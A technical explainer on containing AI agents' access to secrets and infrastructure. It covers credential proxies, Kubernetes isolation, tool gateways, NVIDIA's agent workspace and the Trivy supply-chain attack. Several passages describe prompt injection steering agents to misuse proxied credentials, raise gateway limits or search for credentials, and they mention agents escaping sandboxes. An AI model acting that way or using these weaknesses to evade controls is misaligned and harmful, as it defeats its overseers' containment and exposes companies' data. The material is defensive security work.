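A hardware security module is a device that creates a key, keeps it inside and signs data on request. Cloud providers offer key services that work similarly. To sign a token, a program sends the module the token's fingerprint and gets a signature back. The program never has the key, so an intruder can't copy it from the program and sign tokens on a private computer without leaving a record. An intruder who gains access to the module can sign tokens only until responders remove that access. The module can also record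 every signature, which lets responders find tokens made elsewhere.

Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* explains how an intruder can misuse keys held in a hardware security module (HSM) without stealing them. Programs log in to the module with their own credentials, which companies often distribute through their pipelines and seldom replace. An intruder who takes over such a program, or steals its credential, can request signatures just as the program would.

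Engineers can limit this abuse by having the signing service write the tokens itself. If the service accepts only a workload's verified identity and fills in the permissions and a 15-minute lifetime from its own policy, an intruder can get only an ordinary token for that workload. If it instead signs whatever it receives, the intruder can request a ten-year administrator token and keep using it after losing access.

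The NIST draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) also recommends limiting where services trust each signing key and stating in every token which service should accept it. A stolen key for the test environment then can't produce tokens that production accepts, but only if services check each token's issuer and intended recipient. LevelBlue reports that some identity providers skip these checks or fail to retire old keys.

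### How to divide the secrets store

Agents that use a proxy still depend on the secrets store behind it, and other programs log in to that store directly. Suppose the shop's store contains 300 secrets across development, testing and production, with 20 services in each environment and five secrets per service. A login that can read the whole store exposes all 300 secrets, one that can read a single environment exposes 100, and one that can read a single service in one environment exposes five.

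Separate namespaces, which are partitions inside one running store, are enough to produce these numbers as long as the store works correctly. They don't protect against someone who takes over the store's software or its main administrator account, because both serve every namespace. A separate instance for production, with its own servers, encryption keys and administrators, protects production from a compromise of the test store. The instances must not hold each other's credentials, or an intruder in one can use them to get into the other.

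The same principle works for agents. Infisical divides its credential proxy into vaults and recommends giving each agent access only to specific ones. The shop could create one vault for agents that sort issues and another for agents that edit code, so a compromised issue-sorting agent could not use the code-editing agents' credentials.

Each entry in the secrets store should contain one secret. Policies and logs normally apply to whole entries, so a policy can't allow access to one key in an entry while protecting the rest. At Hugging Face, one permitted read returned 136 keys.

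Ordinary programs also shouldn't be able to list the secrets in the store. The checkout program already has the name of the database password it needs, so it has no reason to see what else is stored. Without a list, an intruder has to guess names, and each wrong guess leaves a refused request in the log. Predictable names are easy to guess, so blocking lists only supplements a narrow read policy. The restriction matters more in Kubernetes, where listing secret objects also returns their contents.

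Administrators of the secrets store need more access than agents do. If they log in through the same identity system as the agents and clusters, an intruder who takes over that system can become an administrator of the store. A separate identity system for store administrators, with hardware security keys, removes this route. The store must not contain credentials for that separate system, because someone who stole them could log in as an administrator.

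The audit log belongs on another system too, where the store's administrators can add entries but not edit or delete them. Otherwise an intruder who takes over the store can remove the evidence. The log should record the caller, the secret's name and the decision, but not the secret's value. Ganesan proposes linking signed records in a chain, so that changing one breaks the chain, and giving evidence of the latest link to the services an agent calls. An intruder could still stop the recording, but the gap would be visible.

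### Decoy secrets

A decoy secret, or honeytoken, looks like a useful credential but gives no access to anything real. No legitimate program needs it, so any attempt to use it is a strong sign of an intruder. Defenders can place decoys in the store, in configuration files and in agents' sandboxes. A good alarm identifies the decoy, so responders know where the intruder found it.

Decoy credentials are more likely to catch an intruder who tries more entries. If five of 100 entries are decoys, an intruder who tries ten at random has about a 42% chance of hitting at least one, while an intruder who tries all 100 is certain to. Decoys are therefore well suited to catching agents that quickly try every credential they find.

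Planted credentials do nothing against an intruder who uses only the credential the agent was supposed to have. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which describes a prototype that uses planted credentials, acknowledges that they detect only attacks that touch them. The prototype, whose results are preliminary, also looks for signs inside the model that the model is about to use a secret, and for slow leaks over a long conversation.

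An agent may also use a decoy by accident while looking for a way to finish a task. Responders should still investigate, because the agent has searched for credentials it did not need. But if such an alarm automatically shut down the whole agent fleet, an attacker could easily stop the company's work by triggering one.

### Can an agent trick the proxy?

Thakker's main criticism is that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority instead of removing it. If the proxy attaches a credential to every request, an attacker who injects an instruction can use the credential without stealing it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after an example that the computer scientist Norm Hardy published in 1988. In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to write to a protected directory where it kept its records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output to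 the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file.

A badly configured credential proxy has the same flaw. Suppose the shop's proxy has a token that can write to all 60 repositories. An agent working on the checkout program reads a malicious issue and sends a request through the proxy to change a workflow in the payroll repository. The proxy adds the token to the request without revealing it to the agent, and GitHub accepts the change.

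Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their employer's proxy. They rated eight threats by likelihood and impact, for a maximum score of 25, before and after adding the proxy. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connection with excessive permissions. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but one would expect this pattern from a control that hides credentials without limiting their permissions.

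Thakker recommends three remedies: an identity for each agent, narrow permissions and a list of permitted destinations.

**An identity for each agent.** If all agents use the same login, the proxy can't give them different permissions. Thakker would let an agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, act under its own identity. An agent doing a task for one person would also carry that person's identity, and could do only what both are allowed to do. This would close the gap in Goel's example of the company-wide assistant. Where possible, the proxy also needs to use different credentials for different agents when it connects to the services behind it. If it uses one GitHub token for all agents, GitHub's own log won't show which agent took an action.

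**Narrow scope.** In the payroll example, GitHub would have refused the change if the token the proxy attached had been limited to the checkout repository. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how far typical permissions exceed what a task needs. An agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the issues in one repository, but a common type of GitHub token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access.

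An agent may need more permissions for its next task, such as write access to repair a failing build. If a person has to approve every extension, approval soon becomes a formality. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. They propose that an agent start with a small set of permissions and lease more for a limited time, with each lease using up part of a budget. A separate credential issuer enforces the leases, so the limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

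The cost rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, the issuer multiplies the cost by 1/(1 − φ). One forbidden combination, which matches Microsoft's rule for agent workflows, is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate externally or change things. The cost is 1.5 times the basic level for a session that has one of the three, and three times for a session that has two. The issuer refuses to grant the third. It also keeps a record of what the session has read, since returning a permission doesn't remove the data from the agent's context. Such a rule would have blocked the GitLost leak. Parkinson and colleagues present a design and a research agenda, and it is not yet known how well the design works in practice.

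The proxy should use a **destination allowlist** to send each credential only to the service that issued it. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the proxy send a GitHub token to an attacker's server. In Ganesan's design, the software that runs the agent reads the destination from the live connection, so the check still works if the model's output names GitHub but the connection goes to another site.

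An allowlist of sites is still coarse, because a request to read an issue and a request to delete a repository go to the same address at GitHub. Thakker warns that even a permitted read can carry data out in its URL. Kenney and colleagues recommend using fixed rules outside the model to check the type of request, the customer whose data it concerns and the amount of data. Such rules are uncommon. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and found that most defences rely on a model's judgement.

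Together, the three remedies largely answer the confused deputy objection for requests outside an agent's task, but they don't help with harmful requests within it. An agent allowed to post comments can post a misleading one, and an agent allowed to deploy the checkout program can deploy a bad version. Those cases need the same pipeline reviews and limits as any other change.

The remedies also don't stop an intruder who takes over the proxy. If 40 agents have three secrets each, compromising one agent that keeps its secrets in environment variables exposes three, while compromising a proxy shared by all the agents exposes 120. The attack on LiteLLM shows that attackers target software that relays agents' requests. Running a separate proxy for each agent, with access to only that agent's secrets, limits the exposure from one compromised proxy to three secrets.

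Thakker also argues that a vault on the same host as the agent only moves the secret. This is true if the agent runs under an account that can read the vault's files or memory. A container or virtual machine around the agent blocks that access, but an agent that escapes may reach the vault. On July 19, OpenAI's agents escaped and took over a host machine. Such an escape would not expose a vault on a different machine, though the agent could still send it requests until responders cut the connection.

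### Terok's vault

Terok, an open-source environment for coding agents, shows how these parts fit together. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) describe it in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*. They developed it at German research centres so that agents could work for long periods without a person approving each command. They first expected a container around the agent to be enough, but soon added an outbound firewall, a credential vault and a local gateway for code. The agent pushes its changes to the gateway, and a person decides which ones to forward to the real repository.

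The vault stores credentials in a database on the host machine, outside the containers. According to terok's *Credentials DB encryption*, the database is always encrypted, and the machine's security chip can protect the passphrase. With that protection, someone who copies the disk can't open the database on another computer. An intruder who controls the running host has a better chance of reading it, because terok has to open the database there.

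When a task starts, terok creates a placeholder, called a phantom token, for each service the agent may use. According to terok's *Vault Integration*, the token records the project, the task and the service. A program on the host checks the token, attaches the real credential and forwards the request. The token alone determines the service, so an agent can't use its token for a language model to access GitHub. This partly answers the confused deputy objection, but the real credential may still allow more than the task requires.

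Terok lets an agent use SSH keys, which many developers use to log in to code repositories, without giving it the private keys. The agent sends signing requests to a program on the host, which returns only the signature, much as a hardware security module does. The agent can keep requesting signatures for as long as it runs.

terok's *vault* describes a separate proxy process for each container, but all the processes use the same credential database. An intruder who exploited a flaw to control one process could therefore expose more than one task's credentials, so separate proxies offer less protection than they would with separate databases.

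Some tools don't work with this design. The code review tool CodeRabbit can't send its requests to a different address, so Terok gives its container the real key. GitHub Copilot doesn't yet work through the proxy. Users who log in to Claude with a subscription have to choose between giving the agent the real token and losing some features. A company using Terok could still have real credentials in some containers, so it would need to check each tool.

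Vyskočil and colleagues evaluate the design by matching its four safeguards to the risks they identified. They explain how the safeguards address twelve combinations of risk and protected system, and they treat dependence on the model's provider and the loss of programming skills as outside the design's scope. They don't report attacking the vault or measuring how well agents perform with it. They assume that the agent can't escape its container, although Terok has an experimental option to run tasks in small virtual machines for stronger isolation.

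## How can orchestrators, access brokers and package proxies be divided?

A credential proxy keeps keys away from an agent, but an orchestrator still manages the machines the agent runs on, and the agent still reaches clusters through access brokers and software libraries through package proxies. Companies can split each of these services into several smaller ones with separate credentials, which limits the damage if one is compromised. To split an orchestrator, they first have to decide which workloads may share a Kubernetes cluster and what those workloads may share inside it.

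### The parts of a Kubernetes cluster

The API server is at the centre of a cluster. People, pipelines and programs send it requests, such as an instruction to run five copies of the checkout program, and it checks each request before accepting it. Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster* describes the whole system as API-driven, so controlling who can use the API server comes first.

Containers run on the cluster's worker machines, called nodes. Each node runs a program called the kubelet, which starts pods on the API server's instructions and has its own credential for connecting to that server.

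A service account is the identity a pod uses when it sends requests to the API server. Administrators attach roles to service accounts, and each role lists permitted actions. If the shop's deployment account has a role limited to the checkout namespace, it can replace the checkout program but not the payroll program.

Namespaces therefore divide what clients may ask the API server to do, but they don't divide the machines. Pods from different namespaces can run on the same node and share its Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. By default, they can also connect to each other. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* explains that network policies can block these connections, but the policies have no effect unless the cluster's network plugin supports them. Some objects, such as storage classes and webhooks, belong to no namespace, so anyone who can change them can affect every team.

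AWS's *Tenant Isolation* describes the cluster as the only strong security boundary in Kubernetes. An intruder who escapes from a container to its node can read all the secrets and storage volumes mounted there. The intruder can also impersonate the kubelet, which may give them access to other nodes.

One of the clusters in the earlier example has 50 services in ten namespaces of five. If the orchestrator spreads them at random over ten nodes, with five services on each, an intruder who escapes to a node reaches services from about four different namespaces on average, even if the roles for each namespace are carefully set.

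### What each boundary still shares

An operator can separate two groups of workloads, such as an agent's test jobs and the payroll program, in several ways. The table shows what the groups would still share under each one.

| Boundary | Kernel | Node credentials | API server | Administrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces on common nodes | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Dedicated nodes | Separate | Separate, but valid on the same API server | Shared | Shared |
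| A virtual machine around each pod | Separate | Shared if an intruder escapes the virtual machine | Shared | Shared |
| Virtual control planes | Shared | Shared | Separate | Shared only for the underlying cluster |
| Separate clusters | Separate | Separate | Separate | Shared if the same accounts manage both |

Dedicated nodes run pods from only one group. Administrators mark the nodes so that the orchestrator keeps other pods away, and add matching rules to the pods that belong there. AWS recommends basing these rules on a protected type of node label, which an intruder with a stolen kubelet credential can't change to attract another group's pods to the node.

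Dedicated nodes don't separate the groups completely, because some system pods, including those that manage networking, have to run on every node with their service accounts. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a skilled attacker could use the permissions of the kubelet or of other pods on the node to reach workloads elsewhere in the cluster.

A virtual machine gives each pod its own kernel. To reach the node, an intruder has to break through both the container and the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not*, part of a reference design for running agents, argues that agents need at least this much isolation. A hosted language model that only answers requests can run in a container, but an agent writes and executes arbitrary code, so an escape could reach any workload on the same kernel. This argument is sound, but a virtual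 machine doesn't limit what an agent can request from the API server. An agent whose service account can delete the payroll program can still delete it from inside the virtual machine.

Virtual control planes give each team its own API server and database, while an underlying cluster runs everyone's pods on common nodes. Teams can then install cluster-wide extensions without affecting each other, but a container escape is as dangerous as in an ordinary shared cluster. The Kubernetes documentation recommends protecting the nodes separately.

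Separate clusters divide everything in the table except possibly the administrators. If both clusters accept the same credential, as at Hugging Face, an intruder can move between them without escaping from a container. A pipeline that deploys to both clusters also links them.

Companies can combine these boundaries. The shop could run its agents in one cluster, with a virtual machine around each agent, and its production programs in another, with namespaces dividing the teams. This puts the strongest boundary between code that nobody has reviewed and the systems that hold customers' data. A company that isn't ready for separate clusters can still give every namespace a name that is unique across all its clusters. Kubernetes recommends this because it makes it easier to move to separate clusters later.

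### Which permissions let a workload take over its orchestrator?

Kubernetes places a service account's token in each pod by default. An agent that only edits code doesn't need to contact the API server, so it doesn't need a token. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends turning this default off and giving tokens only to workloads that need them. These workloads' roles should cover a single namespace where possible and avoid wildcards, because a wildcard also covers any object type added to the cluster later.

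Some permissions allow much more than their names suggest:

| Permission | What it also allows |
|---|---|
| Create pods in a namespace | Using the namespace's secrets and acting as any of its service accounts |
| Create persistent volumes | Reaching the files of the node underneath |
| Read a node's proxy interface | Running commands in every pod on that node, outside the audit log and admission rules |
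| Create tokens for service accounts | Acting as those accounts |
| Edit a namespace's labels | Weakening the admission and network rules that depend on those labels |
| Configure admission webhooks | Reading every object that enters the cluster and, with some webhooks, changing it |

The permission to create pods matters most for agents, because a pipeline or a program that launches agents can't work without it. If the shop lets an agent's test jobs create pods in the checkout namespace but forbids them to read secrets, a job can still start a pod with the database password attached. Kubernetes guidance describes boundaries inside a namespace as weak and recommends separate namespaces for workloads that need different levels of trust. The test jobs therefore need a namespace without production secrets or powerful accounts.

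Permissions can also outlast the account they belonged to. If an administrator deletes a user but leaves the user's role assignments in place, anyone who creates a new user with the same name gets those roles. A company that creates and deletes agent accounts automatically should delete the role assignments along with each account and never reuse a name.

### Blocked access to cloud metadata

An agent without a service account may still be able to get credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which machines query at a local address for information about themselves. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that pods can reach this service by default, and that its responses may include the node's cloud credentials or the kubelet's credentials. An intruder in a pod could use these to act as the node.

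SUSE recommends using network policies to block pods' access to the cloud metadata API, giving the machine's credentials few permissions, and keeping secrets out of the data a machine reads at first boot. Microsoft's *Restricting cloud metadata API access* adds that cloud providers offer restrictions for a whole node or cluster. On AWS, for example, an administrator can limit how many network hops a metadata reply can travel, so that it reaches the machine but not an ordinary container on it.

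A company needs to limit the machine's permissions even if it blocks the metadata service, because network policies fail if the network plugin doesn't enforce them, and a pod that uses the node's own network may avoid the hop limit. If an intruder gets the machine's credentials, a narrow role limits the damage, as it did for one of the identities at Hugging Face.

### Admission rules against privileged workloads

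Kubernetes has a built-in controller for admission rules. According to *Pod Security Admission*, administrators choose one of three levels for each namespace: privileged, baseline or restricted. The baseline level blocks known privilege escalations while still suiting common programs, according to *Pod Security Standards*. If one container in a pod breaks a rule, the whole pod fails the check. An agent's namespace can usually use the restricted level, since editing and testing code seldom requires control of the node.

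The built-in controller applies its rules when somebody creates a pod, so tightening them doesn't remove privileged pods that are already running. Responders have to find and delete those pods separately.

Companies that want more specific rules can install a policy program such as Gatekeeper or Kyverno. The API server sends each new object to this program through an admission webhook and waits for an answer, usually for no more than three seconds. AWS explains that an administrator can configure the webhook to accept or refuse a request when no answer arrives. Accepting unanswered requests leaves the cluster without the rule's protection while the policy program is overloaded or down, so rules against privileged pods should refuse unanswered requests.

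Policy programs can also edit a pod's description, for example to assign it to the right dedicated nodes. AWS recommends adding a second rule to check whether the edit took place, and auditing regularly to find settings that both rules missed.

### A private administrative network

All these checks depend on the API server, so fewer systems should be able to reach it. Cloud Native Now's *The NSA Wants the Network Locked Down* quotes US National Security Agency guidance that the API server should not be exposed to the internet or an untrusted network. The article recommends that administrators connect through a bastion, a protected machine used to enter the private network.

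The network where agents run also counts as untrusted. A private address for the API server offers little protection if the agents' sandboxes are on the same private network. By default, Kubernetes grants a few permissions to callers who haven't logged in, and anyone who can connect to the API server can use them. Network policies can block connections to the server from agents that have no work to do in the cluster.

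Nodes must always be able to connect to the API server, since the kubelet gets its instructions from it. An intruder who escapes from a container can therefore reach the API server by a route that the private network was supposed to close. Only two measures address this, each partially. Running the agent in a virtual machine makes the escape harder, and giving agents a separate cluster limits the intruder to an API server that doesn't manage production.

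### How to split an access broker

In the 200-service example, a broker with one credential gave an intruder access to all four clusters. The company can instead put a connector in each cluster, with a credential that works only in that cluster. The company also needs separate broker instances, for example one for production and one for testing, so that no single program can direct all the connectors.

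No connector should have a standing administrator role. Kubernetes particularly warns against using its built-in `system:masters` group, whose members bypass every permission check and keep this access even if their role assignments are deleted. The broker credential at Hugging Face had this group's access.

Suppose an agent has to find out why the checkout program keeps restarting. With a divided broker, its session could work as follows:

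1. The agent asks the broker for access to the checkout namespace in one cluster. The request identifies the agent and the engineer who assigned the task.
2. The broker checks both identities with the company's login service and looks up what they may do.
3. If the task involves changing production, another person has to approve it.
4. The connector in that cluster opens a 15-minute session with a role that covers only the checkout namespace.
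5. The API server checks each action against this role and records it under the requester's name.
6. The session ends after 15 minutes, or earlier if an administrator revokes it.

If agents need 20 such sessions a week, they use the access for five hours out of 168. A standing role would leave the same access open to an intruder for the other 163 hours.

Kubernetes's impersonation feature suits the fourth step. It lets an account with few permissions of its own act as a named user, whose name then appears in the log. But a connector that can impersonate anyone can act as an administrator, so its role has to list the users it may impersonate and leave out all administrators.

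An intruder who controls the broker could also invent a requester. To prevent this, each cluster can verify a signed statement from the login service instead of accepting the name the broker supplies. The intruder would then have to wait for genuine requests to misuse, which limits the damage to the roles people are using.

NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* sets similar conditions for the broker in its agent design. The broker may not keep its own list of users, because a local account could still work after the company's login service blocks its owner. Sessions must be short, and nothing on the user's computer may store a long-lived credential. When the company revokes a user's access, the broker must end that user's active sessions within seconds. It must also be the only way into the agent's environment, because a second route would bypass its checks.

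A session also needs a clear purpose. NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* describes a signed delegation record that links an agent to a named sponsor for one piece of work. The record lists the task, the resources, the tools, the duration and whether a person has to review changes. The agent's permanent registration only establishes that the agent exists, so it doesn't by itself give access to the checkout cluster. The sponsor can cancel the record when the work is done or something goes wrong.

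### How to split a package proxy

There is little published guidance on dividing package proxies, but OpenAI's failure shows which functions should be separate. Sandboxed agents could write files to OpenAI's proxy, use it to fetch material from the internet and reach its administrative functions. Each of these functions can run on a separate server.

The shop could begin with separate proxy instances for three levels of trust: agents' sandboxes, ordinary builds and production deployments. Each instance would have its own storage, credentials and administrators, and none would have an internet connection. A separate intake server would download outside packages, and no sandbox or build could contact it.

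If an agent needs a new library, a developer requests a specific version. The intake server downloads it and its dependencies, scans the files and records their digests. Once a person or a fixed rule has approved the package, a publishing job copies the files to the serving instances. The agent can then download them but has no permission to change anything. Files never move from the agents' instance to the build and production instances.

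| Measure | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate instances for each trust level | An intruder in the agents' proxy changing what production installs | Agents at the same level still share a server |
| Read-only use | Sandboxes exchanging files through the proxy | A flaw in the server may still allow writing |
| Pre-approved contents | Workloads reaching the internet through the proxy | An approved package may be malicious |
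| Administration from a different network | Sandboxes using a stolen administrator token | The download service may have flaws of its own |

Read-only access to a package proxy works properly only if the proxy's contents are approved in advance. If the proxy fetches packages on demand, a download request makes it contact an outside server and store a new file. The package name in the request can carry data to that server, and the stored file can change what other sandboxes find in the cache. OpenAI's rebuilt proxy still fetched packages on demand, so the next flaw could be exploited through the same route.

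Pre-approved contents also allow much simpler software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends a small, single-purpose trusted computing base, meaning all the parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold. These parts must withstand whatever an agent sends them. Far less can go wrong in a server that only returns files from a read-only disk than in a repository product with user accounts, extensions and connections to outside sites.

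The company's own libraries need separate treatment because build jobs have to upload them. An upload service that accepts files only from the build identity can pass them on for review and publication. Agents' sandboxes don't need access to the upload service.

An intruder who takes over a serving instance could still replace its packages. Clients can detect this by comparing each file with a digest from a signed list that the proxy's administrators can't edit. This protects production only if the list comes from somewhere other than the proxy, because otherwise an intruder could replace both the file and its digest.

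### Agent dispatchers and tool gateways

Companies that run many agents also need software to start them and pass on their tool calls. A dispatcher decides which agents run, where, and under whose identity. A tool gateway sits between an agent and its tools, often using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). One product may do both jobs. Dispatchers and tool gateways are control planes, although teams may think of them as part of the agent.

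A dispatcher that starts agents on Kubernetes needs permission to create pods, which lets it use every secret and service account in the namespace where it creates them. It should have a namespace that contains only agents, and preferably its own cluster. An admission rule can restrict it to approved images and service accounts. An intruder who took over the dispatcher could then start more ordinary agents, but not a program with administrator privileges.

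The dispatcher is also the right place to set limits on a whole task. If each agent may start three others, and this continues for five generations, the task has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents. If each may make 100 tool calls, the task can make 36,400 calls without any agent exceeding its own limit. The dispatcher can count a task's agents and stop it from starting more, and the gateway can apply one limit to their combined calls.

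Rules that depend on what an action means belong in the tool gateway. A firewall may detect only an encrypted connection to GitHub, and an operating system detects a program sending data. The gateway can detect that an agent working on the checkout program has asked to merge a change to payroll. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this difference a semantic gap, meaning that the policy describes actions in different terms from those available where it is enforced.

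CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes an MCP gateway that the security company uses for its own agents. The gateway refuses calls to any tool that isn't on an approved list, then checks the details of the remaining calls so that an agent can't use a permitted tool on a forbidden destination. It also limits how often agents call each tool and how much data they send or receive. When the gateway refuses a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can look for a permitted way to do the task. A hijacked agent gets the same explanation, which may help an attacker learn the limits.

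A tool gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. An agent that also has a shell can run a command that does the same thing as a forbidden tool. CrowdStrike checks shell commands separately and acknowledges that neither check can substitute for the other. An agent that found a third way to act would avoid both, so CrowdStrike also relies on operating-system restrictions, a virtual machine and a closed network beneath the two checks. It requires a new check before giving agents any new way to act.

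CrowdStrike reports that none of its offensive agents has escaped its sandbox so far. The claim is based on the company's own tests, and CrowdStrike sells products for securing AI agents. Some of the layers may also be inactive in a given experiment.

### Why shouldn't a gateway change its own limits?

An agent that can change the gateway's settings can raise or remove the limits placed on it. For example, an injected instruction could tell the agent to raise its allowance from 100 calls to 100,000 and then start copying data.

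CrowdStrike's system pauses when an agent asks for wider access, a higher limit or a change to the policy. A designated operator decides, and the system refuses the request if nobody answers in time. Approval lasts for either one action or the rest of the run. If a policy file fails to load, the run stops, because starting without a policy would give the agent more freedom than anyone had approved. Teams can make the company's standard policy stricter but can't relax it.

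The gateway shouldn't be able to edit the policy either, because a small flaw in it could then permanently increase every agent's permissions. A separate service can write and sign the policy, and the gateway needs only the key for checking signatures. The gateway should also refuse older versions unless an administrator authorises one. Otherwise an intruder could bring back a signed policy that the company had withdrawn because it granted too much access.

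An intruder who takes over the gateway completely can make it ignore signed policies. The damage then depends on the credentials the gateway holds and the checks in the services behind it. The shop would therefore run separate gateways, with different credentials, for agents that sort issues and agents that deploy software. Narrow credentials also reduce the confused deputy problem, which affects gateways as much as credential proxies.

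### NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace

NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* combines many of these measures in a design for agents that work for one employee. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the design, which uses OpenShell, its open-source software for confining agents. NVIDIA offers OpenShell as part of a platform with its own BlueField-4 hardware. However, companies can use equivalent software, and the design works with several kinds of virtual machine.

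Each employee gets a virtual machine that runs the agent. The employee's laptop only displays the work, so the agent can continue when the laptop is off, and an intruder in the virtual machine doesn't get direct access to the laptop. The design assumes the company already patches and monitors its virtual machines, and adds controls in two phases.

Phase I of NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* places controls around the virtual machine in five steps: give each user a managed machine, require the company's normal login, block all network destinations except approved ones, require a person to approve changes to other systems, and collect the logs in one place. Only the platform's operators can add a destination, so neither the user nor the agent can approve one during a session.

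Phase II adds controls inside the virtual machine. OpenShell or similar software restricts which files, programs and network connections the agent can use. A credential proxy supplies keys, and requests to language models go through approved services. The software checks every tool call against a signed policy.

NVIDIA's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation* describes how that policy reaches the virtual machine. Staff write and review the policy in a Git repository, a release process signs it, and the virtual machine receives it as read-only files. A small program inside the machine checks the signature and passes the rules to the confinement software, which reports back which policy is active. An agent that could merge changes into the policy repository could widen its own permissions, so the repository needs the same branch protection as deployment code.

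NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* lists which controls remain after different kinds of compromise:

| What the intruder controls | What remains in Phase I | What Phase II adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, for example through prompt injection | Network allowlist, human review of changes, logs | Confinement inside the machine, credential proxy, a policy check on each call |
| An ordinary program in the agent's process | Network allowlist and process limits | Limits on system functions; the proxy still holds the secrets |
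| The virtual machine's operating system | Detection from outside, shutdown, a rebuilt image, revoked login | Protection against changes to the signed policy; protected secrets if the proxy runs elsewhere |
| The hypervisor or the control plane | Outside the design's scope | Outside the design's scope |

Phase II's confinement software depends on the virtual machine's kernel, so an intruder who controls the kernel can stop a policy from being enforced without changing the signed file. NVIDIA's claim that enforcement survives a compromise of the virtual machine's operating system is therefore too broad. Phase I's outside controls would still work, and so would a credential proxy on another machine. The design provides for such a proxy in its version for regulated organisations. Other companies that adopt Phase II would need one too to protect their keys from such an intruder.

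Phase I should come first, as NVIDIA proposes, because it limits even an intruder who has defeated everything inside the virtual machine. Phase II is better suited to the more common problem of an agent that follows a bad instruction using its ordinary permissions, because it can check individual tool calls. NVIDIA's documents describe a design and what each control is meant to do, but they provide no evidence from attacks on a working system.

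The design separates employees' agents from each other much better than it divides the services they share. All agents reach the company's internal network through the same broker and the same pair of intermediate servers. NVIDIA acknowledges that the design's other guarantees depend on the broker. A company could run a separate broker and pair of servers for each trust level, so that an intruder who took over the set used by experimental agents would not also control the route used by payroll agents.

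The workspace is also allowed to reach package repositories. An allowlisted package proxy with internet access would give the workspace an indirect path around NVIDIA's allowlist, so the company would have to divide that proxy as well.

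## How are these systems cut off during an incident, and in what order?

A company that has divided its pipelines, secrets stores and brokers can shut off one part during an incident while the rest keep working. Responders have to stop the intruder from getting new credentials before they replace the stolen ones, or the intruder may collect the replacements too. This may have happened to the maintainers of Trivy, the vulnerability scanner whose altered version stole secrets from LiteLLM's pipeline, in March 2026.

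### The Trivy compromise

Trivy is an open-source project from Aqua Security. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the start of the attack to late February, when attackers used a misconfiguration in the project's GitHub Actions environment to extract a privileged access token. Proulx's *20 Days Later* (2026) identifies it as the token of a service account called aqua-bot. At least 33 workflows across Aqua's open-source repositories used the token, so anyone who held it could change many projects. Proulx's employer, BoostSecurity, had identified the vulnerable workflow three months earlier.

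The attackers used the token to publish a malicious version of Trivy's editor extension, according to GitGuardian. They also damaged the main repository. Robert, an independent blogger, found that nearly all ways of installing Trivy depended on the releases stored there.

On March 1, the Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials. Aqua later found that the team had missed some, and that the attackers had kept access through credentials that still worked. The project's advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), suggests how this could have happened. The team took a few days to replace the credentials and did not revoke all the old ones at once, so the attackers could have used a token that was still valid to read the new secrets. The security company Snyk quotes the team as saying that "attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

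It is only partly known which credentials survived. Proulx first reported that the team had never replaced the main aqua-bot token, then corrected this. Scheduled jobs that used the token failed six times in a row between February 28 and March 1 and then worked again, which suggests someone had replaced it. The key that signs some of Trivy's packages, in use since 2019, was unchanged after the second attack. Robert criticises Aqua for not explaining how many credentials it missed or why.

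At about 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attackers used aqua-bot to start Trivy's release pipeline, which built and published a malicious version of the tool. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub action, so pipelines that requested those versions received altered code. Aqua says the team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38, but the advisory shows that the altered action remained available for another nine hours, until about 05:40 the next morning.

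On March 22, while Aqua was bringing in the response firm Sygnia, the attackers published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public library of container images. They also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. According to the advisory, the attackers uploaded the images using separately compromised Docker Hub credentials, without going through GitHub. The malicious release job of March 19 had access to the project's Docker Hub credentials, so the attackers may have taken them then.

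In early March the team had turned on immutable releases, a GitHub setting that prevents changes to a published version. According to the advisory, this protected the one version label that the attackers did not redirect, although Aqua also suggests that they had reasons to leave it alone. Aqua reports no sign that the attack reached its commercial products, which have separate repositories, pipelines, secrets and signing systems. Robert points out that Aqua has not published an outside audit of this separation.

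### How many secrets did the Trivy attack expose?

Elastic writes that the Trivy compromise exposed 33,000 secrets across nearly 7,000 machines, but these figures almost certainly belong to a different attack, the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm, which spread through JavaScript packages in November 2025. GitGuardian analysed the data that worm stole and counted 33,185 unique secrets, of which 3,760 still worked when the company checked them. In a later report on leaked secrets, GitGuardian counted 6,943 compromised machines in the same data.

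GitGuardian examined 30,353 public repositories that used Trivy's action and found that 474 had run a malicious version. The true number is higher, because the sample left out private repositories and any whose workflows had not changed since the start of 2026. GitGuardian did not count the secrets those runs exposed.

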